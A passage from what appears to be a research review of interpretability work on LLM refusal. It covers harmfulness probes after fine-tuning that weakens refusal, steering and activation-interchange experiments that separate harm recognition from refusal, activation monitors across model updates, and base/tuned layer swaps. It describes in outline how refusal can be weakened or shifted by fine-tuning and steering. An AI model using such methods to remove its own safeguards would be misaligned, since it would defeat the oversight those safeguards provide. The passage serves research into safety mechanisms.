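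Refitting the harmfulness probe raised its median retention at the template's last token from 0.38 to 0.67 in the models with weakened refusal. Roughly half of the loss therefore occurred because the models encoded the information differently. The rest occurred because no linear probe could separate the two groups as well at that token after training.

A more serious problem is that the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. A probe could partly learn to recognise the style of each dataset, and would then keep working even if the model became worse at recognising harm. Length doesn't explain the result, because pairs of requests with equal word counts gave the same pattern. But on requests from other datasets, the probe at the request was less accurate even in the original models, flagging only 27% to 51% of the harmful ones. In the models with weakened refusal, median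 retention on these other datasets was 0.84 at the request and 0.46 at the template's last token.

XSTest provides a better check because its safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Where refusal had weakened, median retention on XSTest was 0.96 at the request and 0.80 at the template's last token. This gap is much smaller than on the main requests. It is smaller still in Ministral 8B, where retention was 0.80 at the request and 0.73 at the template.

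Cao and colleagues conclude that the distinction between harmful and harmless requests survived in every fine-tune that weakened refusal. This is well supported for their main requests, but the other tests do not rule out a modest loss at the request itself. A general failure to recognise harm still seems unlikely, because most models kept nearly all of the separation between the two kinds of request on XSTest.

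Another weakness of probes is that one with enough freedom can memorise labels, so high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (John Hewitt and Percy Liang, 2019) addresses this with control tasks, in which each word gets an arbitrary label and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, so a probe that scores 95% on real labels and 80% on arbitrary ones has a selectivity of only 15 points.

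This is mainly a concern for refitted probes, because a frozen probe can't memorise anything new. But a frozen probe can still rely on superficial cues it learned when first fitted, and comparing it with a text-only classifier helps to detect this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) made this comparison for four base models. On XSTest, the harmfulness probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. On prompts from another benchmark, the probes reached only 0.67 to 0.84, against 0.64 for the text. They also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful, so they were detecting the appearance of harm as well as harm itself.

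### From the base model to the tuned model

Cao and colleagues started with finished chat models, so their results don't show what happens when a base model first becomes an assistant. Tsatsos fitted probes to base models and applied them unchanged to the instruction-tuned versions. Every model received the same plain text, without a chat template, and the probes used the average state over the last eight prompt tokens. The probes' AUC on XSTest changed by −0.006 to +0.027 for the instruction-tuned versions, and by −0.011 to +0.010 for versions fine-tuned on another model's written reasoning.

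The probes kept working even though the direction that separated safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. This is possible because a linear probe detects only movement along its own weight vector. If the two groups formed equally round clouds and only the direction between them rotated, by θ, a frozen probe would keep cos θ of the separation, or 87% for a 30-degree rotation. In the versions trained on written reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98%, slightly more than their rotations predicted, perhaps because the states had partly turned in directions that the probe does not detect.

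Measuring the rotation therefore doesn't replace testing the probe. Tsatsos also measured 38 directions based on labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". After the training on written reasoning, most of these had rotated about as much as the safety direction, so its rotation was not unusual.

In the single-author preprint *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tracked a "moral subspace" in OLMo 3 7B through training. The subspace is defined by three directions, each computed from the difference between the model's average states for moral and neutral texts. Its cosine similarity to its final pretrained form rose from 0.869 early in pretraining to 0.999 at the end. SFT then rotated it by about 40 degrees, lowering the cosine to 0.757. It barely moved after that, with cosines of 0.757 to 0.759 through preference training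 and reinforcement learning.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in probes for whether a prompt seems to be part of a test. The probe directions for the SFT, DPO and final reasoning versions of OLMo 3 were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998. The base model's direction was further from these, with a cosine of 0.72 (about 44 degrees) in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (about 34 degrees) in the 32-billion-parameter model.

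In both cases, most of the change came with SFT. But a rotation of this size doesn't show that SFT changed how the model interprets moral texts, because later layers may have adapted to the new encoding. The later stability also doesn't show that the model's interpretations stayed the same. A direction represents a whole contrast, such as harmful versus harmless, and a request can move along it while the direction stays fixed. For instance, after reinforcement learning, a model could place "How do I kill a stuck process?" nearer the harmful end of the same direction.

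Reblitz-Richardson also reports that a probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every checkpoint, including those from pretraining. A score that is always perfect can't reveal an improvement or a moderate loss. It may also mean that moral and neutral texts are easy to tell apart from their words alone.

Probes for grammar and word meaning give similar results. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of three models, using sentence pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". They fitted new probes to each model and found no significant difference between base and chat versions in how well the probes identified the acceptable sentence. But when they asked the models to choose the better sentence, the chat versions did significantly better on grammar. Across the base and chat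 versions, probes scored 97% on syntax, while the models' own choices scored 56%.

To correct for what a probe could learn from irrelevant patterns, He and colleagues also trained probes on one random vector per sentence. They multiplied the original score by 2(1 − P), where P is the score on random vectors. If P is 0.5, the score doesn't change, but if P is 0.6, a score of 0.95 falls to 0.76. Even with this correction, a non-significant difference doesn't prove that tuning left the knowledge unchanged, and recognising bad grammar is only a small part of understanding a request.

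Other probes did become more accurate with post-training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probes for whether a statement is true made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo 3 than on the base model, however many labelled examples the researchers used. In OLMo 2 7B, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether a probe could recover information from the prompt that the model was supposed to track. Probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95% with SFT and then levelled off. At the same stage, the model's failures to recall the information fell from 194 to 58 in 400 attempts. SFT therefore did more than change the wording of the answers. It may have improved how the model tracked this information, or it may have put information that was already there into a form that a linear probe could use.

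### Training after which probes do fail

A probe that still works after training is informative only if it would have failed had the model's reading of the instruction changed. One way to check is to train a model to believe something different and then probe it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines false facts implanted in models by training on synthetic documents. Ordinary truth probes tended to classify the implanted facts as true, so these probes can register a change in what a model represents. But for most of the facts, adversarial probes found a direction that classified the implanted facts as false while still classifying known true statements correctly. Whether training appears to have changed a belief fully or only partly can therefore depend on the probe.

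*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) uses a truth probe to measure how strongly a model still favours a true fact after training on a false one. The measure is the average probe score of the true statements minus that of the false ones, divided by the spread of scores on unrelated prompts. In one set of experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, models that still favoured the truth more strongly gave more misaligned answers to other questions (r = 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). This correlation suggests the probe detected something relevant to behaviour beyond the trained answers, but it doesn't show that still favouring the truth caused the misalignment.

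Frozen harmfulness probes sometimes fail after a model is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested them after various updates. The harmfulness probes' AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 36% of tests. That figure includes updates that only stored the weights at lower precision, which rarely harmed any of the probes in the study. Refitting the probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, as did mapping between the old and new states without using labels. Fine-tuning had therefore mostly changed how the models encoded harmfulness rather than erasing it. Duan applied the probes at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, the same position where Cao and colleagues found the loss, so the two studies don't conflict.

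A frozen probe can stop working when training changes how a model encodes information. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, but a linear mapping plus an offset restored them in all nine cases. The paper also describes a separate failure in which refitted probes lost accuracy too, which means training had removed the information.

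*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest account of when this kind of loss might happen. Luo, Lee and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each hidden symbol can take several interchangeable forms, like synonyms, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of these forms. The models soon stopped producing the other forms, but when those forms appeared earlier in a sequence, the models still interpreted them correctly and used them to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training, around the time the internal states for the missing forms began to diverge from those for their synonyms.

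These models lost the behaviour first and the understanding much later. Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to how the weights move. The training signal against producing the missing forms pushes the weights consistently in one direction, so after t steps they move a distance proportional to ηt, where η is the learning rate. Random noise in the updates partly cancels out, so it moves them only in proportion to η√t. If the consistent push changes the behaviour and the accumulated noise erodes the representations, cutting the learning rate to a third should make the behavioural change take three times as long and the forgetting nine times as long. Experiments at three learning rates agreed with this prediction. Pulling the weights back toward their pretrained values could also prevent the forgetting without slowing the behavioural change.

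The researchers found the same order in a small model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal states began to lose the distinction between coherent and scrambled French only after that. If the same holds for harmfulness, the 200-step runs by Cao and colleagues may have been too short to erode the model's internal representation of harmfulness. Step counts aren't comparable between such different models, so only longer runs could settle this.

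None of these studies shows a frozen harmfulness probe failing at the request's last token. Luo and colleagues come closest to showing a lost reading, but they fitted new probes at each checkpoint instead of using frozen ones. They fitted these probes to the forms that remained in training and tested them on the missing forms.

### Information the model has but may not use

A successful probe shows that information is available in the model's states, but not that the model uses it. Cao and colleagues state this limit and make no causal claim about either position. A fine-tuned model could still carry the harmfulness signal at the end of the request while later layers did not use it, which would be a change in coupling. The signal could also be a by-product that never affected refusal, in which case its survival would not help explain why refusal weakened.

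The experiments with the artificial grammar also tested whether the models used the missing forms to make predictions. During reinforcement learning too, a model's use of information can change without a matching change in probe accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found that OLMo 3 7B's recall of information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps of training on code, while refitted probes showed no trend. The model may still have had the information but used it less. According to the paper, however, the lack of a detectable trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant.

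Harmfulness is also only one property of a request. Training could leave a model's representation of harmfulness accurate while changing how the model interprets what the user wants, how long the answer should be or whether a question is rhetorical. For example, a harmfulness probe couldn't show whether a model interprets "Can you make this shorter?" as a request for a rewrite or as a question, because it is harmless either way.

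For that case, researchers could train a probe to distinguish clear requests for a rewrite from similarly worded questions, then freeze it and apply it to the ambiguous message before and after the model's training. If the ambiguous message's score moved toward the rewrite side while the clear messages' scores stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the model's reading had changed. If the ambiguous message's score also stayed the same but the model rewrote more often, a change in policy would be more likely. To test whether the response depends on the internal state the probe reads, researchers would have to alter that state and check whether the response changes.

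## Steering and exchanging internal states within one model

Researchers can alter a model's internal state while it processes a request to test whether later layers use the information that a probe finds there. If they measure two different responses, they can also get evidence about what the model uses that information for.

*SafeDepth* (2026) shows why this extra step matters. At layer 16, a linear probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946. But changing one decision about which later computation the model ran could still reverse the outcome, so the response didn't depend only on the information the probe could read.

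### How steering and interchange work

To steer a model by harmfulness, researchers record its states for harmful and harmless requests, as they would to fit a probe. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives a direction v. They then run the model on a new request and replace its state h at the chosen layer with

h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers compare the response with the one the model gives without the push. Dong and colleagues used the same technique to shift how readily models chose to act.

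An interchange moves part of a state from one request to another. The two requests should match as closely as possible, like "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The researchers run the model on one of them (the source) and save its state. While the model processes the other (the target), they replace its state with

ĥ = h_target − P h_target + P h_source,

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along some chosen directions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a more general version, which first converts the state into new coordinates, then swaps one block of them and converts back. If P keeps the whole vector, the operation is ordinary activation patching.

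Steering adds the same vector to the model's internal state for every request, and researchers can make that vector as large as they like. An interchange replaces the chosen part of the state with a value that the model produced for a real request, so it usually disturbs the model less.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked whether a model that refuses a request has recognised harm or has only learned when to refuse. They studied the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

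At each token, they computed one cluster of states for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. Harmfulness and refusal go together in both clusters, so telling them apart requires looking at the model's mistakes, which are harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused.

| | Closer cluster at the request's last token | Closer cluster at the template's last token |
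|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless request that the model refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The models' internal states group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's response at the end of the template. Of the neighbouring tokens Zhao and colleagues checked, the request's last token was the only one where the states for both kinds of mistake (refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones) grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

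*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises another explanation for the result at the template token. The states there might still represent harmfulness, and the model might have given the wrong response because it misclassified these particular requests. Clustering can't rule this out, so Zhao and colleagues turned to steering.

One study took a harmfulness direction from the request's last token and a refusal direction from the template's last token. The two directions were nearly unrelated in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, yet adding either one made the models refuse harmless requests. A rise in refusals therefore couldn't show whether a direction changed how harmful a request seemed or just made refusal more likely.

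### The reply inversion task

To separate recognising harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues used a task in which the two lead to opposite words. They put each request into a sentence beginning "User wants to" and added "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'". The correct answer for a harmful request is therefore "Certainly", which usually goes with agreement, and for a harmless one it is "No", which usually goes with refusal.

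| Effect of the added direction | Ordinary harmless request | Question about a harmless request | Question about a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Complies | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Makes requests seem more harmful | Refuses | "Certainly" | "Certainly" |
| Makes refusal words more likely | Refuses | "No" | "No" |

For harmless requests such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

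This experiment applies the second-use test to steering. Adding the harmfulness direction changed both the models' refusals and their answers to the question, as a change in how they understood the instruction would. Making "Certainly" more likely wouldn't explain this, because the same direction made the models refuse ordinary requests. The weights stayed fixed, so training couldn't have changed the policy for the second response between the two measurements.

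Zhao and colleagues conclude that steering along the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, which goes a little further than their evidence. The model already answers "No" for harmless requests, so a direction that favours refusal words would keep that answer even if the judgment changed. For harmful requests, steering changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". This is more likely because it favours the word "No" than because it makes the requests seem harmless, which is hard to believe of a direction that also produces refusals. But if steering favours the word itself, the answer doesn't show whether the model's judgment changed.

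Reblitz-Richardson repeated the steering on newer models, and the main result held up in one but not in another. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's answers and, at first, 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's. In a stricter test that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length, adding the harm direction reversed none of Llama's answers and even shifted them towards "safe". An earlier attempt had found no effect, apparently because the steering was too weak.

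The task also doesn't yet show how training affects these directions, because it compares two directions in one finished model. Zhao and colleagues do report that fine-tuning that reversed models' refusals had minimal impact on their internal belief about harmfulness. This agrees with the frozen-probe results. However, they define this belief by the cluster an internal state falls into, so their result doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model still uses the belief.

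Running the inversion task before and after training would help tell the two changes apart. If steering along the harmfulness direction still changed the answer to the question as often as before but produced far fewer refusals, training would have weakened the link between harmfulness and refusal. Training may also change the overall size of the internal states, so to keep the comparison fair, researchers could set the steering strength for each model to the distance between its average states for harmful and harmless instructions.

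### What refusal and moral judgment use in OLMo 3

A harmful request usually differs from a harmless one in many ways, so it is unclear which difference a refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson used interchange to compare refusal with moral judgment in OLMo 3 7B. The experiment used 42 matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly.

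For each pair of requests, Reblitz-Richardson transferred part of the internal state from one to the other, then measured how far the state at the template token just before the response shifted along a refusal direction and a moral judgment direction. The judgment direction came from comparing states just before the model approved of something with states just before it disapproved.

The moved part contained either the full difference between the requests or only its component within a "moral" subspace. The subspace consisted of the k directions that varied most in the differences between paired moral and neutral texts. For refusal or judgment, the transfer is

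R(k) = effect of moving k moral directions / effect of moving the full difference.

| Moral directions moved (k) | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) | Transfer to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.66 |

With 16 directions, the patch reproduced about two-thirds of the full effect on judgment but only a quarter of the effect on refusal. The refusal figure stopped rising after three directions, near the 0.33 that a single harm direction produced. Random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo 3 depends on harm, while moral judgment draws on much more of what the model represents about morality.

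The contrast between the two columns is more convincing than the claim that refusal depends on harm. If one harm direction accounts for a third of the effect on refusal, something else must account for the rest. Part of the rest could come from a more complex representation of harm that a single direction doesn't capture, but the experiment doesn't identify the source.

The sample is also small. The confidence interval for the overall gap between judgment and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to determine whether there is a gap. The refusal curve had much the same shape in the original 23 pairs and in 19 new ones, although the new pairs alone gave an uncertain result. All the analyses used the same set of pairs for the judgment curve, so the new pairs didn't retest it.

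Both measurements are also internal to the model, and a shift along the refusal direction does not necessarily produce a refusal. On a separate set of requests with increasingly harmful aims, OLMo 3 refused only about 17% even at the most severe level.

When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgment direction from OLMo 3's states at layer 16, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 62% to 74%, while removing any of five random directions left it at 62%. Refusal may therefore use some of the information behind moral judgment after all, or the judgment direction may overlap with something else that affects refusal.

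In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, moving the moral subspace at layer 12 transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment. Moving the harm direction alone transferred only 0.59 of the effect on refusal, so refusal in this model seems to draw on broad moral content. In Qwen2.5 7B, moving the moral subspace transferred 0.54 of the effect on refusal. This was more than the 0.38 for the harm direction, but not clearly less than the share for judgment, and the test had only 19 pairs.

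The effect of a patch can also depend on the layer where it is applied. At layer 16 of Llama, moving harmful content into a harmless request changed the refusal measure. Moving harmless content into a harmful request had no clear effect at that layer, but it did in earlier layers. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to Llama settling on a refusal early, so that a patch at layer 16 comes too late. A patch may therefore have no effect because the model has already used the information.

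These differences between models affect which question can serve as a second use of the same reading. In OLMo 3, the model's answer about whether a request is morally wrong may depend on information that hardly affects refusal, so training could change that answer without changing what produces the refusals. The answer to a question about harm, like the one in the inversion task, should depend on information closer to what affects refusal. In Llama, either question might work.

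### How the two directions relate across layers

The choice of layer also affects whether steering can separate harmfulness from refusal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5 7B, their cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no peak in the middle layers.

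If two directions have a cosine of 0.1, a push of length 1 along one also moves the state by 0.1 along the other. The higher the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions, the more a push along the first also moves the state along the second. Steering Llama at layer 12 might therefore fail to separate the two even if later layers represent them separately. Reblitz-Richardson's broad result for Llama also comes from layer 12, so it may partly reflect where the patch was made.

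In Llama's late layers, the harmfulness direction from the request stayed aligned with one that Chua and colleagues computed from the first 32 tokens of the response. This suggests that the harmfulness direction isn't specific to one token. Across five model families, however, the separation between harmfulness and refusal at the prompt was clearer in some models than in others.

In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the signal for harm was fairly weak and peaked at layer 9. The change in internal state that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 raised the probability of refusal words at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and never reached the output.

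The steering may have failed because a single change at one layer was too weak or came too late, or because later layers corrected it. The failure therefore doesn't show that harm has no effect on whether the model refuses. Successful steering is stronger evidence that a model uses some information than failed steering is that it doesn't.

A low cosine also doesn't establish that two directions are independent. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) show in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that even perpendicular directions can interact when researchers intervene on them. Later layers don't simply add up their inputs, so changing the state along one direction can alter the effect of another. The inversion task is therefore better evidence for a separation than the cosine of 0.1 in Llama 2.

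### Objections to steering evidence

Steering can put a model into a state that no real request would produce. Even exchanging parts of two normal states can do this, as Grant and colleagues show with a simple example. Suppose normal states fill a circle of radius 1, and an exchange combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. They found similar departures from the normal range when they applied several common methods to real networks.

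Such a departure doesn't matter if it has no effect on later layers. But it can also produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that the model never uses for real requests. In the inversion task, "Certainly" would then show how the model responds to an artificial state rather than how it judges harm.

To test how easily researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models. The pathways were designed to be inactive on all the test prompts and active only under some interventions. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from normal states were worse than chance at identifying the successes that relied on these pathways, because the misleading interventions tended to look more normal than the genuine ones. So checking that a steered state is close to normal states is not enough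 to rule out a hidden pathway.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in later layers. The figure was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5 7B, but that test excluded the main directions that carried the relevant information, then used optimisation to find others that would change the answer. Zhao and colleagues used simple differences between averages, which weren't optimised to produce a particular answer, so their results are probably less likely to depend on such unusual activity. Liu and Chen's check can also miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

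Steering with random directions is a more basic check, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), random directions produced the choices under study in 8% to 19% of trials, compared with at most 1.5% without steering. A fear direction produced them in 3% to 16% of trials, no more than random directions did. In an OLMo experiment on story events in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), random steering changed the measured outcome by 7 to 8 percentage points, although the direction of interest had a much larger effect. Llama's failure in the stricter version of the inversion task shows why this comparison is needed.

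Llama's slight shift towards "safe" may be more than noise. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports directions that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. These directions appeared in three models, including OLMo 3 7B, and the reversal was consistent across inputs. The study steered the outputs of individual attention heads, so its results may not explain Llama's behaviour. Still, even if a probe detects harmfulness accurately, adding its direction may not make requests seem more harmful.

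A direction can also carry several properties at once. Harmful requests may be more hostile, urgent or concerned with crime than the harmless requests in the comparison, and the difference between the averages will include these differences too. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering towards commonsense morality also affected other behaviours, including bias. Its effect on morality ranged from almost nothing in Qwen2.5 7B to an improvement of up to 21.2% in Llama 3.1 8B.

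Harmfulness may not be a single property. *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that different kinds of harm in OLMo 3 7B have related but distinct directions. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. A direction averaged over categories could therefore work well for one kind of harm and badly for another. Researchers could check this by testing the direction from one category, such as fraud, on another, such as violence.

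The inversion question may also trigger a trained habit. Refusals often explain that a request could cause harm, so safety training may have linked the state at the end of a harmful request directly to agreeing that the request "could cause harm". Steering would then activate this link, and the model would answer "Certainly" without using any interpretation of the request that it also uses to decide whether to refuse. Keeping the weights fixed doesn't rule this out, because they would already contain the habit.

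Swapping the answer words would test part of this explanation. If the question asks for "No" when a request could cause harm and "Certainly" when it couldn't, adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request should change the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction is instead linked directly to the word "Certainly", the answer should not change. The refusal direction should also favour "No" in this version, so researchers would need both the original and swapped questions to separate the two directions.

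This swap might not rule out a habit of agreeing that something is harmful, since the model would only have to express it with a different word. A better test would avoid asking about harm. For example, researchers could show the model two harmless requests, add the harmfulness direction only while it processes one of them, and ask which one a moderator should look at first. If the model chose the steered request more often than it did with random directions, a habit tied to the original question would be much less likely to explain the result.

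## Swapping early and late layers between a model and its tuned version

Steering and interchange show what information a finished model uses. Researchers can find out what training changed by building a hybrid from the early layers of one version of a model and the late layers of another. The late layers can usually process the other version's states because both versions have the same architecture and tuning starts from the base model's weights.

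Swapping layers is informative, even though several of the results below count against a neat division in which early layers interpret requests and late layers choose responses. If that division held, combining the base model's early layers with the tuned model's late layers would pair the old reading of a request with the new response policy, so the swap would separate the two directly.

### The four-cell test

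Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, gives the base model and the tuned model the same plain prompt and lets each pick its most likely next token. As long as they agree, the shared token joins the text and the process continues. At the first disagreement, t⁺ is the tuned model's choice and t⁻ is the base model's. With U for the source of the early layers and L for the source of the late layers, the margin is

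Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻).

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. Each one-logit increase in the margin multiplies the odds of t⁺ over t⁻ by about 2.7.

Writing B for the base model and T for the tuned one, there are four combinations. The effect of replacing the base model's late layers with tuned ones can then be measured on either model's early states:

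Δ_B = Y(B, T) − Y(B, B)

Δ_T = Y(T, T) − Y(T, B).

The interaction is the difference between these effects (C has nothing to do with the criterion c of signal detection theory):

C = Δ_T − Δ_B.

Suppose that, after "Can you make this shorter?", the base model starts its reply with "Yes" and the tuned model starts with the first word of a rewritten paragraph. The margin of that word over "Yes" is −2 in the base model and +3 in the tuned one. Given these two values, the hybrids could still behave in quite different ways.

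| | Y(B, B) | Y(B, T) | Y(T, B) | Y(T, T) | Δ_B | Δ_T | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late change works alone | −2 | +3 | −2 | +3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Early change works alone | −2 | −2 | +3 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late change depends on early change | −2 | −1 | 0 | +3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the last row, the tuned late layers add 1 logit on base states (from −2 to −1) and 3 logits on tuned states (from 0 to +3), so C is 3 − 1 = 2.

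C is zero in the other two rows, although a different half of the model changed in each. It measures only how much the two changes depend on each other, so Zhou recommends reporting Δ_B with it. If late layers did contain the response policy, the first row would indicate a changed policy, and the second a changed reading that the old policy could already handle. The third row fits a new reading together with a policy that uses it, but also other joint changes.

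### Results for released models

OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, nearly matches the first row. With the boundary at layer 19 of 32, its late layers raised the margin on mathematics prompts by 3.43 logits on the base model's states and by 3.28 on the tuned model's own states. C was therefore −0.15, and its confidence interval included zero. The rise on the base model's states makes the odds of the tuned model's token about 31 times higher.

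One could plausibly describe this as a new response policy applied to the base model's existing understanding of the request, since that model presumably already recognises mathematics problems. But the late layers might also have become better at the mathematics itself, which is neither an understanding of the request nor a response policy in any interesting sense.

Instruction tuning gave a different pattern. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the tuned late layers raised the margin by 0.76 logits on base states and 2.44 on tuned states. The late layers therefore had less than a third of their usual effect when the earlier computation came from the base model. C averaged +1.68 and was positive in every pair, ranging from +1.25 in Llama 3.1 8B to +2.53 in Mistral 7B. The tuned late layers made the tuned model's token the most likely one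 in 22% of cases on base states and 51% on tuned states.

Zhou also compared seven tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,400 prompts, which included factual questions, reasoning problems, formatting instructions and ordinary conversation.

| Tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B | C (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu after SFT | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation | +1.39 |
| Meta's own instruction-tuned version | +1.57 |
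| Hermes 3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu after DPO | +1.73 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning | +2.20 |

All seven started from the same weights, so differences in architecture or pretraining can't explain the spread. Extra training alone doesn't explain it either. When Zhou continued pretraining the base model on code or biomedical text, the model's predictions of new text in those fields improved by nearly 5%, but C stayed within 0.02 of zero on the common prompts. On biomedical prompts, C reached +0.28 for the biomedical version.

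For Tulu, C grew most between SFT and DPO, but in the probing studies of OLMo 3, most of the change in direction happened during SFT. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a direction can stay fixed while later layers come to depend on it more. Each Tulu checkpoint also diverges from the base model at different points, so the three values for Tulu come from partly different tokens. Zhou doesn't attribute the increases to particular training stages.

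### Familiar instructions and meaningless codes

Released models differ in so many ways that we can't tell which part of their training raised C. To find out, Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML, and text with the answer's characters reversed. In one version of the training, Zhou requested the format with an ordinary instruction. In the other, Zhou replaced the instruction with a meaningless code, such as ::DAX::, using a different fixed code for each format.

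Both versions used the same problems and responses, the same 1,928 examples and the same number of updates. Three random seeds for each combination of version and base model gave 12 fine-tuned models.

The test used 117 new problems in all four formats, or 468 cases. t⁺ was the first token of the correct response. For t⁻, Zhou used the base model's most probable token other than t⁺ after a prompt with neither an instruction nor a code, so that the comparison was the same for both versions.

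| Base model | Seed | C with familiar instructions | C with codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3 4B | 62 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The codes raised C in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. Every model used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, and the weights changed by similar amounts in both versions, so the difference doesn't come from one version having learned less. Zhou suggests that the base model already represents the format a familiar instruction asks for, and that the tuned late layers can use that representation. The base model's early layers haven't learned what a new code means, so the tuned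 late layers depend more on early layers that have.

This experiment seems to be the nearest thing to a positive control for a changed reading, although Zhou doesn't describe it that way. Nothing would lead a base model to treat ::DAX:: as a request for JSON. If it does so on new problems after training, it must have learned what the code means. The ordinary instructions required no comparable learning, because pretraining text contains plenty of requests for JSON. A test that detects new readings should therefore give different results for the two versions, as this one did, even though the responses were identical.

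A rule linking each code to a format is arguably already a reading of the code, even if the model may only have learned to start with a curly bracket whenever it sees ::DAX::. A stricter test could check whether the model can also use the rule another way, for instance by choosing which of four responses fits the code. If it could produce the right format but not recognise it, "reading" would be a generous description of what it had learned.

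A positive control also shows only that the test can respond to a new reading, and other kinds of new learning might raise C just as much. Researchers could check this by training a model to give an unfamiliar response to a familiar instruction, such as answering every request for JSON in an invented format. If C rose as much as it did with the codes, C would be measuring new learning in general.

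### Why C has no fixed meaning

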